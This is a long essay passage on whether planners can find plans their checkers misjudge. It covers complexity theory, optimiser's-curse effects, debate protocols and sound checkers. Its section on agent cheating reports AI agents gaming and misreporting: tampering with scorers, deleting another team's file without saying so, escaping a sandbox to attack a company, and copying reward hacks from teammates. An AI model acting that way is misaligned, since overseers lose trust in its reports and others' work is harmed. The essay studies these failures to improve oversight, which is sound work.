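In Heuristica, the algorithm that works may differ from one source of problems to the next, so a planner that knows which checker it faces can choose a source on which that checker does badly. In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved that if P ≠ NP, every deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that tries to decide satisfiability errs at least one time in six on some samplable distribution of formulas, for infinitely many input sizes.

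They also proved that an efficient procedure, called the refuter, can find such errors. Given the algorithm's description and a size, the refuter outputs at most three formulas. For infinitely many sizes, the algorithm is wrong about at least one of the formulas.

The theorem also applies to plan checkers, because we can turn a plan checker into an algorithm for satisfiability. For each formula, we run the checker on the matching clause-checking plan and reverse its answer.

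Gutfreund and colleagues say the result rules out a sixth world, Super-Heuristica, in which NP is hard in the worst case but one algorithm does well on every samplable distribution. If NP is hard, the success of any fast checker depends on where its plans come from.

### How the proof works

The algorithm, $B$, takes a formula and returns yes (satisfiable) or no (unsatisfiable). The proof first turns $B$ into a program $S$ that searches for a satisfying assignment. $S$ runs $B$ on the formula and stops if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, $S$ sets the first variable to true and then to false, and runs $B$ on both of the resulting formulas. It continues with one that gets a yes, repeating this step until every variable has a value, and then tests whether the assignment satisfies the original formula.

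$B$'s answers may contradict each other. Suppose it answers yes for $(p \lor q) \land \lnot q$. Setting $p$ to true leaves $\lnot q$, and setting $p$ to false leaves $q \land \lnot q$. If $B$ answers no for both, at least one of its three answers is wrong, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two shorter formulas is. Here $B$ is wrong about $\lnot q$. If $S$ instead reaches a full assignment that doesn't satisfy the original formula, $B$ was wrong about the last formula, which has no variables left.

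Now consider the statement that some satisfiable formula of length $n$ exists for which $S$ finds no satisfying assignment. If this is true, it has a short proof, namely the formula and an assignment that satisfies it, since anyone can run $S$ to confirm that it fails. The statement therefore belongs to NP, and a standard translation turns it into a formula $\varphi_n$ that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. The refuter runs $S$ on $\varphi_n$. If the statement is true, there are three possible outcomes:

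1. $B$ contradicts itself. The refuter outputs the formulas involved.
2. $B$ answers no for $\varphi_n$. That is wrong, so the refuter outputs $\varphi_n$.
3. $S$ finds an assignment that satisfies $\varphi_n$. This assignment contains a satisfiable formula $\psi$ on which $S$ fails. The refuter runs $S$ on $\psi$, and either $B$ contradicts itself or it wrongly answers no for $\psi$.

So if $B$ can solve $\varphi_n$, the refuter can use $B$'s answers to find a mistake, and otherwise $\varphi_n$ is itself a formula that $B$ gets wrong. The statement must be true for infinitely many $n$, because otherwise $S$ could solve satisfiability in polynomial time with the addition of a finite table of exceptions.

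The figure of one in six arises because the refuter's output may have length $n$ or the greater length of $\varphi_n$. To produce formulas of one fixed length, a sampler runs the refuter for two values of $n$, which gives up to six candidates, and picks one at random.

### Raising the error rate

Gutfreund and colleagues proved an error rate of only 3 per cent for randomised algorithms, assuming that NP has no efficient randomised algorithms. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, noticed that their method gives a rate of almost one in six if the sampler may vary the length of its formulas, and then raised the rate to almost one in three.

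The old method picks one of the three formulas with equal probability. Even on a formula where a randomised algorithm's majority answer is wrong, the algorithm may give that answer only slightly more than half the time, so the overall error rate can be as low as half of one third, or one sixth. Vereshchagin's sampler runs the algorithm many times on each formula. If the more common answer for some formula comes up less than two thirds of the time, the sampler outputs that formula. The less common answer then comes up more than a third of the time, so the algorithm errs more than a third of the time whichever answer is right.

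If the algorithm is more consistent than that on all three formulas, the sampler picks the less consistent ones more often. Suppose the algorithm always gives the same answer on two of them and gives its usual answer 75 per cent of the time on the third. If the sampler picked all three equally often, the algorithm would err only 25 per cent of the time when the third formula was the one it usually gets wrong. If the sampler instead picks the third formula half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the algorithm errs 37.5 per cent of the time, whichever formula it usually gets wrong.

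Random guessing is wrong half the time, so one half is the highest error rate that such a theorem could guarantee. Vereshchagin left open whether this rate can be reached for satisfiability. Gutfreund had already proved a rate close to one half for problems on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and above, provided that they have no efficient randomised algorithms. These problems include verifying meta-operators with bounded costs.

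### What would a planner gain?

The refuter needs the checker's code because $\varphi_n$ describes the checker's computation. But keeping the code secret may not be enough protection. Gutfreund and colleagues cite Atserias's version of the theorem, for checkers that are small circuits, in which the refuter only needs to query the checker and see its answers.

The size of $\varphi_n$ is a more serious obstacle. A checker that runs for an hour at a billion steps a second takes 3.6 trillion steps, and a formula that describes them all needs trillions of variables. The refuter then has to run the checker on that formula. The refuter is efficient only in the theoretical sense, since if the checker takes $n^a$ steps, the bound on the refuter's running time is $n^{d a^2}$ for some constant $d$.

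The guarantee also holds for infinitely many sizes but not for all of them, and the sizes where it holds could be so far apart that none is of practical use. Vereshchagin showed that the guarantee holds for every size under the stronger assumption that every efficient solver fails on some formula of length between $n$ and $n^c$, for a fixed $c$ and every $n > 1$.

The refuter also doesn't show which of its formulas the checker gets wrong, or in which direction. If the checker wrongly calls a formula unsatisfiable, it approves an invalid plan. If it wrongly calls a formula satisfiable, it rejects a valid plan, which may delay the planner but does no other harm. A checker that makes only the second kind of error would never approve an invalid plan.

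Gutfreund and colleagues asked whether a refuter could output a satisfiable formula together with a satisfying assignment that the algorithm misses. They called this a dream-breaker, because it would let anyone confirm the failure. Vereshchagin cites a later proof that comes close to providing one. If NP has no efficient randomised algorithms, then for every efficient solver there is a sampler that almost always produces a satisfiable formula and a satisfying assignment, and the solver misses the assignment at least two thirds of the time. This again holds for infinitely many sizes. A planner with such a sampler would have both a plan and an initial state from which it fails. The danger arises only if the reviewer approves a plan because the solver found no such state, since a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

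Because the distribution depends on the checker, a reviewer could respond by switching checkers, but the planner could then apply the refuter to the new one. The same is true if the reviewer adds a table of known mistakes to the old checker, since the repaired checker is also an efficient algorithm and still makes other mistakes.

Gutfreund and colleagues also found a single distribution that works against every efficient algorithm, though sampling from it takes slightly more than polynomial time. The sampler picks a program at random from a list that grows slowly with $n$, runs it, and outputs the result. For any given algorithm, the list includes a refuter once $n$ is large enough. But a 1,000-bit refuter could have about $2^{1000}$ programs ahead of it on the list, so the sampler would almost never pick it.

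Given these limits, the theorem supports the pessimist only in principle. Unless P = NP, no fast checker is reliable against every efficient planner. The theorem doesn't show that a planner could find a real checker's mistakes with a practical amount of computation. It also doesn't show that a planner would need such an elaborate method, since trial and error might be enough against a checker that often makes mistakes.

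### Hard inputs have short descriptions

Average-case and worst-case complexity are the same under the universal distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan credit this result to Levin and present a later proof by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. The universal distribution makes strings with short descriptions likely by giving each string $x$ a probability roughly proportional to $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, with no time limit.

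For any algorithm, the slowest input of length $n$ has a short description, because a program can find it by running the algorithm on every input of that length and outputting the one that takes longest. This program contains only the algorithm's code, a few instructions and the number $n$, so the slowest input has a probability of at least about $2^{-k}/n^2$, where $k$ depends on the algorithm but not on $n$. If the algorithm is efficient on average for this distribution, under Levin's definition, then it takes at most polynomial time on an input with that probability. It is therefore efficient on every input.

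The result supports the pessimist less than it seems to. No program can sample from the universal distribution, because no program can compute $K(x)$ in general. The short program that finds the slowest input may run for exponential time, so a planner could describe its checker's worst plan in a few lines and still be unable to produce it. If the checker's code takes 10,000 bits, the worst plan's guaranteed probability is only about one in $2^{10000}$.

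### Easier problems and unbroken ciphers

Fortnow (2024), in *Rethinking Heuristica*, observed that people can solve more and more of the NP problems that come up in practice, while cryptography "remains unscathed". We seem to live in both Heuristica and Cryptomania, which is impossible, because NP problems are easy on average in Heuristica and cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. Fortnow concluded that Heuristica, as Impagliazzo defined it, doesn't describe practical problem-solving, and that theorists need a new model that does, though he didn't offer one.

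On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics. A few days earlier, Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that Anthropic's models had found a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The company says the attack poses no risk to current systems. These findings don't rule out Cryptomania, which requires only that some public-key system is secure, but they show that problems designed to be hard can be easier than their designers believed.

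SAT researchers suggested to Fortnow that problems are hard only when people design them to be hard. If so, ordinary plans should be easy to check, and a planner would produce hard ones only by aiming for them. The evidence only partly supports this. A clause-learning solver's time grew exponentially on 148 families of hardware formulas that nobody designed to be hard, and random formulas near the threshold are hard even though a very simple procedure generates them.

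A commenter on Fortnow's post argued that difficulty in practice is partly social. Users avoid patterns that defeat SAT solvers, so developers have little reason to deal with them. Both groups usually want the solver to succeed, whereas in cryptography one side wants it to fail. Rewarding a planner for plans that are easy to verify would similarly encourage it to avoid its checker's weak points. Rewarding it only for approval would not, though whether it would come to produce plans that hit those weak points depends on how it searches and what it learns from the checker's answers.

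## Do planners drift towards plans that their checkers misjudge?

A planner can end up with plans that its checker misjudges even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. If it generates many plans and keeps only those that pass, some will have passed by mistake, and these make up a larger share of those kept when good plans are rare. Experiments have found a similar effect with both human and AI checkers. In nearly every case so far, though, the checker failed because of a missing test or too little time or skill, not because the check was computationally hard.

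### Reasons to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst case and argues that people often confuse them. The table applies five of these reasons to plan review.

| Reason to assume the worst | Answer to the objection that hard plans are far-fetched |
|---|---|
| The planner is optimising against the checker | They are unusual, but the planner is searching for them |
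| Most of the plans that the planner might produce are bad | They aren't far-fetched, because they are common |
| A checker that copes with the worst case copes with every easier case | Even if they never come up, a checker built for them will be safe |
| Extra effort does the most good in unusually bad cases | They are unlikely, but this is where work makes the most difference |
| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | Each is unlikely, but it is still worth preventing them all |

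Only a planner that optimises against its checker is an adversary. Some of the other reasons to consider the worst case don't imply that hard plans will turn up. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with suggesting that we separate the question of when to expect things to go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases in which they do. Cryptographers, for example, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't think this usually happens, but a method that is secure under that assumption is also secure when nobody is listening. A checker's designer can study the hardest plans for the same reason, without claiming that any planner will submit them.

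How much the rarity of bad plans should reassure us depends on how the plan is chosen. Suppose that one plan in a million exploits a mistake in the checker. If the planner picks a plan at random, the risk is one in a million. If it is looking for a plan that exploits the mistake, rarity protects the reviewer only as long as the planner can't search enough plans to find one. Shlegeris therefore rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small fraction of possible actions would be disastrous.

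He reasons differently about the procedure that trains an AI system. That procedure isn't aimed at producing a harmful system, so the chance of getting one depends on how common harmful systems are among those it might produce. But if a harmful system emerges and tries to get past its overseers, blocking some of its strategies achieves little, because it can use another.

Unlikely failures can also add up without any adversary. A plan that could fail in a hundred independent ways, each with a probability of 1 per cent, has a 63 per cent chance of failing.

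### Corner cases without malice

Ordinary optimisation also tends to produce plans that rely on a model's mistakes. Suppose a delivery company's model gives a van's capacity as 1,000 kilograms, but the true limit is 980. If loads are spread evenly between 500 and 1,000 kilograms, only 4 per cent of them exceed the true limit. But a planner that minimises the number of trips will fill the van to 1,000 kilograms whenever it can, so its plans will regularly break that limit.

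In linear programming, where the costs and limits are linear, a problem that has a best solution normally has one at a corner of the permitted region, where several limits apply at once. A planner that looks for the cheapest plan therefore tends to choose one where errors in the limits matter most. Such a plan may be trivial to check. In the van example, the checker only has to compare two numbers, and it approves the plan because one of them is wrong.

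Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose a planner generates plans until one passes. Let $p$ be the share of its plans that are valid and $f$ the share of invalid plans that the checker wrongly approves. If the checker approves every valid plan, the share of approved plans that are valid is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

The table shows how this share falls as the task gets harder for the planner, when the checker wrongly approves 1 per cent of invalid plans.

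| Generated plans that are valid | Approved plans that are valid |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make the planner more likely to get a plan approved, but they don't make the approved plan more likely to be valid. In 2024, Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied this limit in language models that make repeated attempts against imperfect verifiers, such as incomplete sets of tests for a program. An incomplete set of tests misses a mistake because nobody wrote a test that would catch it.

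The outcome is worse if the planner keeps the highest-scoring plan instead of the first one that passes. Suppose one plan in a hundred is good and scores 9 out of 10, while one in a million is worthless but scores 10 because of a scoring error. A planner that considers a thousand plans will almost certainly choose a good one, and has only a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing a worthless one. A planner that considers ten million will almost certainly choose a worthless one. Decision theorists call this tendency to overrate the best-scoring option the optimiser's curse. A planner that stopped at the first plan to score 9 or more would choose a worthless one only about once in 10,000 times, however many plans it could have considered.

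### Does a planner have to aim for approval?

There is reason to expect this drift in a planner that optimizes only for a high score, because exploiting a mistake in the checker works as well as solving the problem and is often easier. A more capable planner can predict its checker's judgments better, so it should find more of these mistakes. Correcting the known mistakes still leaves the planner able to find others. New circumstances also create new mistakes. For example, a planner moved from a simulated warehouse to a real one has options that nobody tested. Simple goals don't avoid the problem, since the checker has to be right about every plan the planner can produce, including very strange ones.

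The opposing argument is that people don't have to build planners in this way. By analogy, a house builder who wants the house to stand and one who wants the inspector's signature do the same work as long as the inspector checks everything that matters. If the inspector never measures the foundations, the second builder has a reason to save on concrete, but the first doesn't, even if they know about the gap too.

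Similarly, a planner can use an evaluation to choose between plans without making a high evaluation its goal. It would generate plans by working out how to deliver the parcels. A plan that exploits a flaw in the evaluation usually involves quite different steps from one that delivers parcels, so the planner is unlikely to hit on it by accident. On this view, if a planner is searching for its checker's weaknesses, its designers have already made a serious mistake, and improving the checker is the wrong remedy.

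Developers can't simply install the first builder's motives in a planner. They often train it by rewarding plans that some checker approves. If the checker wrongly approves a plan during training, that plan is rewarded, and the planner becomes more likely to produce others like it. A capable planner can also invent plans unlike any it has tried, and its own idea of the goal may be wrong about some of them.

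But training can only strengthen what the planner did, so a planner that never came across a particular checker error couldn't learn to exploit it. The two sides can therefore agree that a wide enough search for high scores will find the checker's errors, and still disagree about whether real planners search for high scores. The answer may depend on how often the checker errs during training and how widely the planner explores, both of which experiments can measure.

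### Training against a judge

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a language model on human approval made evaluators more likely to misjudge its answers. The evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer, so the result applies to hurried reviewers and could occur even when the questions are tractable.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers to school-level mathematics problems, and its solutions became harder for people to check. Training with a smaller model as verifier made the solutions easier to follow. School mathematics isn't computationally hard to check. The solutions became harder to check because the reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning was readable.

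Later experiments replaced the human evaluator with a language model. In one, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a language model learned to solve mathematics problems using rewards from an AI judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.) The problems had known answers, so the researchers could check the judge's scores against them. The scores rose throughout training, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell.

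Anyone who saw only the judge's scores would have concluded that the model was still improving. Yet the researchers could mark each answer by comparing it with the correct one. The judge did not have the correct answers, and its mistakes mattered more as the model learned which solutions the judge scored highly.

A model that judges its own answers has the same weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that training a model on its own verdicts, without correct answers to compare with, makes its answers more convincing but not more accurate.

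Debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to convince a judge, can help. In the experiment on mathematics problems, training with debate reduced reward hacking. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. It found no such benefit from training a single "consultant" to persuade the judge without an opponent.

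The judge still has to be good enough to follow the debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, using strong models as debaters and weaker ones as judges. Debate gave better results only when the judge's ability was above a threshold. These results concern the judge's skill and incentives, and don't show that any of the questions was intractable.

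### Flaws that neither side can find

Some flaws are so hard to locate that even an expert opponent doesn't help. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to judge arguments too long for a person to read. The debaters repeatedly narrow their disagreement to a smaller claim, until the judge can settle it directly. For example, a dispute about a large change to a program might narrow to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up.

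*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes trials from around 2020 in which people debated physics questions. Judges had to answer five out of five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the physics would be difficult for them. Barnes and Christiano found that a debater defending a wrong answer could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

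Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Otherwise, every step the judge checks is correct, just as it would be in a sound argument. The opponent can insist that the argument contains an error, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

A judge can't identify bad arguments by their length or complexity, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano give partial examples of honest arguments about physics. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on an individual step, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

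Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. One debater shows with a fast test that the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The other claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. One of these claims must be false, but the first debater can't tell which. If they could reliably tell for any $X$, they could keep halving the range of possible factors and find the smaller prime after about a thousand questions.

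In this example, finding the flaw is computationally hard, as far as anyone knows, although showing that the argument has one is easy. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, because an error in the short proof about the test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They saw no similar clue in the physics arguments.

The physics arguments posed a different kind of obstacle, though. Reading every step would have exposed the flaw, so the participants' difficulty was in finding it efficiently. The trials also don't show how often the problem arises. Barnes and Christiano give no win rates, and when a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the errors, the reply was "Not systematically".

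The trials changed what Barnes and Christiano expected of debate. In theory, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, including verifying meta-operators, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can essentially trust only conclusions in a class called MA. For these conclusions, someone can write out a complete argument that a fast randomised program can check.

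In a debate about a conformant plan, the opponent wins by naming an initial state from which the plan fails. An opponent with unlimited computing power will always find such a state if there is one, but an opponent with an ordinary SAT solver may miss it. The judge will then see the same debate as if the plan were valid.

### A debate that doesn't require finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol, first published in 2025, in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the error. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly.

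The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it is wrong. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false, but neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover says that one of these estimates is too low, and the person judges that subclaim next, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is

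$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that the estimate is too high. It can gain only if it knows something about the flaw's location that the estimator doesn't. The estimator can be confident that the original claim is false without knowing which part is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any given prover, there is an estimator whose errors gain the prover almost nothing on average, and which doesn't need much more computing power than the prover. The estimator here adapts to the prover, whereas in the theorem about refuters, the source of hard inputs adapts to a given checker.

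The theorem shows that a small enough estimator exists but doesn't provide a practical way to build one, because the method in the proof needs access to the correct answers. The bound on the estimator's size also grows like $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. Ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion, so each round can have only a few.

An honest prover also needs the argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose that 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, so we conclude that most studies support it. About 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion. If we pick those 50 at random and change their answers, each supporting study has a one in four chance of being changed, and the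 conclusion is certain to change. So $\rho$ is about 4, even though there are 300 studies.

Many plans are much less stable than this because they fail if any single step fails. If a claim consists of $q$ subclaims that must all be true, and each has probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the claim can be wrong with probability up to $q\varepsilon$, so $\rho = q$. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, training needs around $\rho^d$ debates to produce a useful signal, where $d$ is the number of rounds. For a plan of 1,024 steps that the prover halves ten times, this is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ debates, so the protocol requires as many debates as there are steps to check.

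Backups improve stability. If a plan sends three vans, all of which would arrive, but needs only two, $\rho$ is 1.5 instead of 3. The protocol therefore suits plans with some redundancy better than plans that depend on every detail.

If an argument isn't stable, an honest prover may lose, but the estimator can still resist false claims. The protocol therefore errs in the same direction as a sound but incomplete checker. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds on average over a source of questions rather than for every plan. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

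Training may not produce the behaviour that the theorem describes. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator games and found that the trained agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the agents can learn in training. A good estimator may exist even if training doesn't find it, so these failures don't show that checking the claims was intractable.

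### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table gives some of the results.

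| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

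Small differences in this table could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to explain that way.

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests that planners don't inevitably cheat more as they improve. Developers' training choices may explain much of the difference, but this comparison can't separate them from other changes between models.

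In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A program could have prevented the deletion by looking up whether anyone was using the file. A checker that measured only the free space would have approved the result.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found cheating in every model it tested for cheating. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system by a permitted route. The models cheated without being prompted to, at rates ranging from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

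Comparing two strings is about as easy as a check can be, but it shows only that the agent has the right string, not how the agent got it. Asking the agent doesn't settle this, since AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating.

These rates could be too low if the testers missed some cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually rely on people or language models to detect it, and that both can be unreliable. The benchmark instead plants opportunities to cheat in its tasks, so a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes detection more reliable for the planted opportunities, but an agent may also find others.

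Agents sometimes try to deceive the checker. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Pessimists expect this behaviour from a planner that pursues only a high score, but one incident can't show how common it is.

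Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

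Rejecting cheats didn't stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

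A planner that learns from other planners' submissions may therefore pick up a checker's weakness without discovering it itself. It learns from rejected plans too, so a reviewer who shares them to explain what went wrong might make the problem worse. But the weakness in the experiment with visible tests was again simple, since the agents knew that passing those tests was enough.

The known failures are mostly simple, which isn't surprising. Suppose that one plan in a thousand passes because a test is missing, and one in a trillion passes because the check is too hard. A planner that tries plans at random until one passes is a billion times more likely to stop at a plan of the first kind. The experiments would look much the same whether or not the rarer plans existed, so we can't use them to predict what planners would do once people had filled the simpler gaps.

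Even then, random trial and error would rarely reach the harder plans. A trillion attempts at one per second would take about 32,000 years. A planner that learned from each rejection might reach the harder plans much sooner, but it would still need a reviewer who approves plans that the checker couldn't settle.

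## Can a reviewer refuse the plans it cannot check?

A reviewer can refuse a plan without deciding whether it is valid. They can give the checker a fixed amount of time for each plan, approve the plans it proves valid in that time, and refuse the rest. Plans that are too hard to check in that time then never go ahead, however good the planner is at finding them.

### What hardness costs

This rule needs a sound checker, one that never approves an invalid plan. A sound checker stays sound under a time limit, because an unfinished check doesn't count as an approval. But unless P equals NP, every fast, sound checker refuses some valid plans. A checker that refused every plan would also be sound, so a checker's usefulness depends on which valid plans it refuses.

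A reviewer must have a proof that a plan works before approving it, because a search for faults can miss one. The search program in Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem about finding a checker's mistakes never finds fault with a valid plan, but it may miss the fault in an invalid one. If a reviewer approved every plan in which the program found no fault, the only mistakes would be approvals of invalid plans, which are the dangerous kind. The reviewer can instead require a SAT solver's proof that no failing state exists.

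The theorem still guarantees that a fast, sound checker makes mistakes, but each mistake is a refusal of a valid plan. The procedure in the theorem looks for contradictions in the checker's answers. For example, the checker might refuse a plan, yet approve it if a certain valve is assumed to start open and also if the valve is assumed to start closed. Those two cases cover every possibility and the checker is sound, so the plan is valid, and a reviewer who learns of the contradiction can safely approve the plan.

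A sound checker also prevents a planner from getting a bad plan approved through repeated attempts. The planner does need more attempts if the checker rejects some valid plans. For example, if one generated plan in 10,000 is valid and the checker recognises only half of the valid plans, the planner needs 20,000 attempts on average to get one approved.

### A checker that tracks only what is certain

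Palacios and Geffner's K0 translation is a simple example of a fast, sound checker. It replaces each fact $p$ with two new facts, $Kp$ ($p$ is certainly true) and $K\lnot p$ ($p$ is certainly false). If neither holds, $p$ is unknown. At the start, only the facts the model states outright are certain. The plan passes if every part of the goal is certain at the end.

Each effect of the form "if C holds, L becomes true" turns into two rules:

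1. If C is certainly true, L becomes certainly true.
2. Unless C is certainly false, L stops being certainly false.

The second rule prevents false certainty. Suppose a door is known to be shut, and an action opens it if a switch is on. If the switch's position is unknown, the checker can't treat the door as either shut or open after the action.

The translated problem contains no uncertainty, so checking a plan takes one simulation, however many initial states are possible. In one of Palacios and Geffner's examples, $q$ is true at the start, $p$ and $r$ are unknown, and the goal is to make both $p$ and $r$ true. Action $a$ makes $r$ true if $q$ is true, and makes $p$ false if $p$ is true. Action $b$ makes $p$ true if $q$ is true. The table traces the plan that performs $a$ and then $b$.

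| Stage | Certainly true | Recorded as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $q$ | $p$, $r$ |
| After $a$ | $q$, $r$ | $p$ |
| After $b$ | $p$, $q$, $r$ | none |

The checker approves the plan after one simulation, although there are four possible initial states. It still loses some information. After $a$, $p$ is certainly false, because $a$ makes it false if it was true and otherwise leaves it unchanged. K0 records $p$ as unknown because it doesn't check the two cases separately.

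That loss does no harm here, but it leads K0 to refuse the plan in the first section's example. There, $p$ or $q$ is true at the start, the goal is $q$, and a single action makes $q$ true if $p$ is true. The plan is valid, but neither fact is certain at the start, so K0's list starts empty. The action's first rule requires $p$ to be certain, so the list is still empty at the end.

The K1 translation approves this plan by reasoning about cases. It records what would be certain if $p$ had been true at the start, and separately what would be certain if $q$ had been. After the action, $q$ is certain in both cases. The model guarantees that at least one case applies, so K1 treats $q$ as certain. More generally, the K*i* translation uses cases drawn from up to *i* of the initial constraints at once. It takes polynomial time for any fixed *i*, and it misses no valid plan if the problem's conformant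 width is at most *i*.

Palacios and Geffner's planner, T0, tries K1 first. If K1 produces no plan, T0 switches to a translation that is complete but can be exponentially large. A reviewer could similarly run a quick, sound check on every plan, run a slower check on the plans that fail it, and refuse any plan that neither check has approved when time runs out.

### Describing the problem differently

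A reviewer usually needs only one good plan to pass. Palacios and Geffner therefore define a problem's effective width as the smallest *i* for which the K*i* translation has a solution. The effective width is never larger than the conformant width and can be much smaller.

Sortnet, the problem of choosing comparisons that sort any input, shows how much the description can matter. The compact version represents each entry as one bit, which is enough because comparisons that sort every sequence of zeros and ones also sort every sequence of numbers. K1 has no solution in this version. Comparing two entries puts them in the right order, but each bit could still be zero or one, and the model has no fact for their order.

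Palacios and Geffner rewrote the problem using a fact for each pair of entries to represent which is smaller. The conformant width is still at its maximum, but K0 is now enough, so the effective width is zero. Their method solved versions with up to 20 entries, while the planners Conformant-FF and POND solved none with more than three. The description is longer, since 20 entries form 190 pairs, but checking a plan takes one simulation instead of about a million.

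A low effective width guarantees only that some valid plan will pass. The reviewer may still refuse a different list of comparisons that sorts correctly. Someone also has to check that the new description matches the original problem, though an organisation that reviews many similar plans would have to do this only once.

### The Linux kernel's verifier

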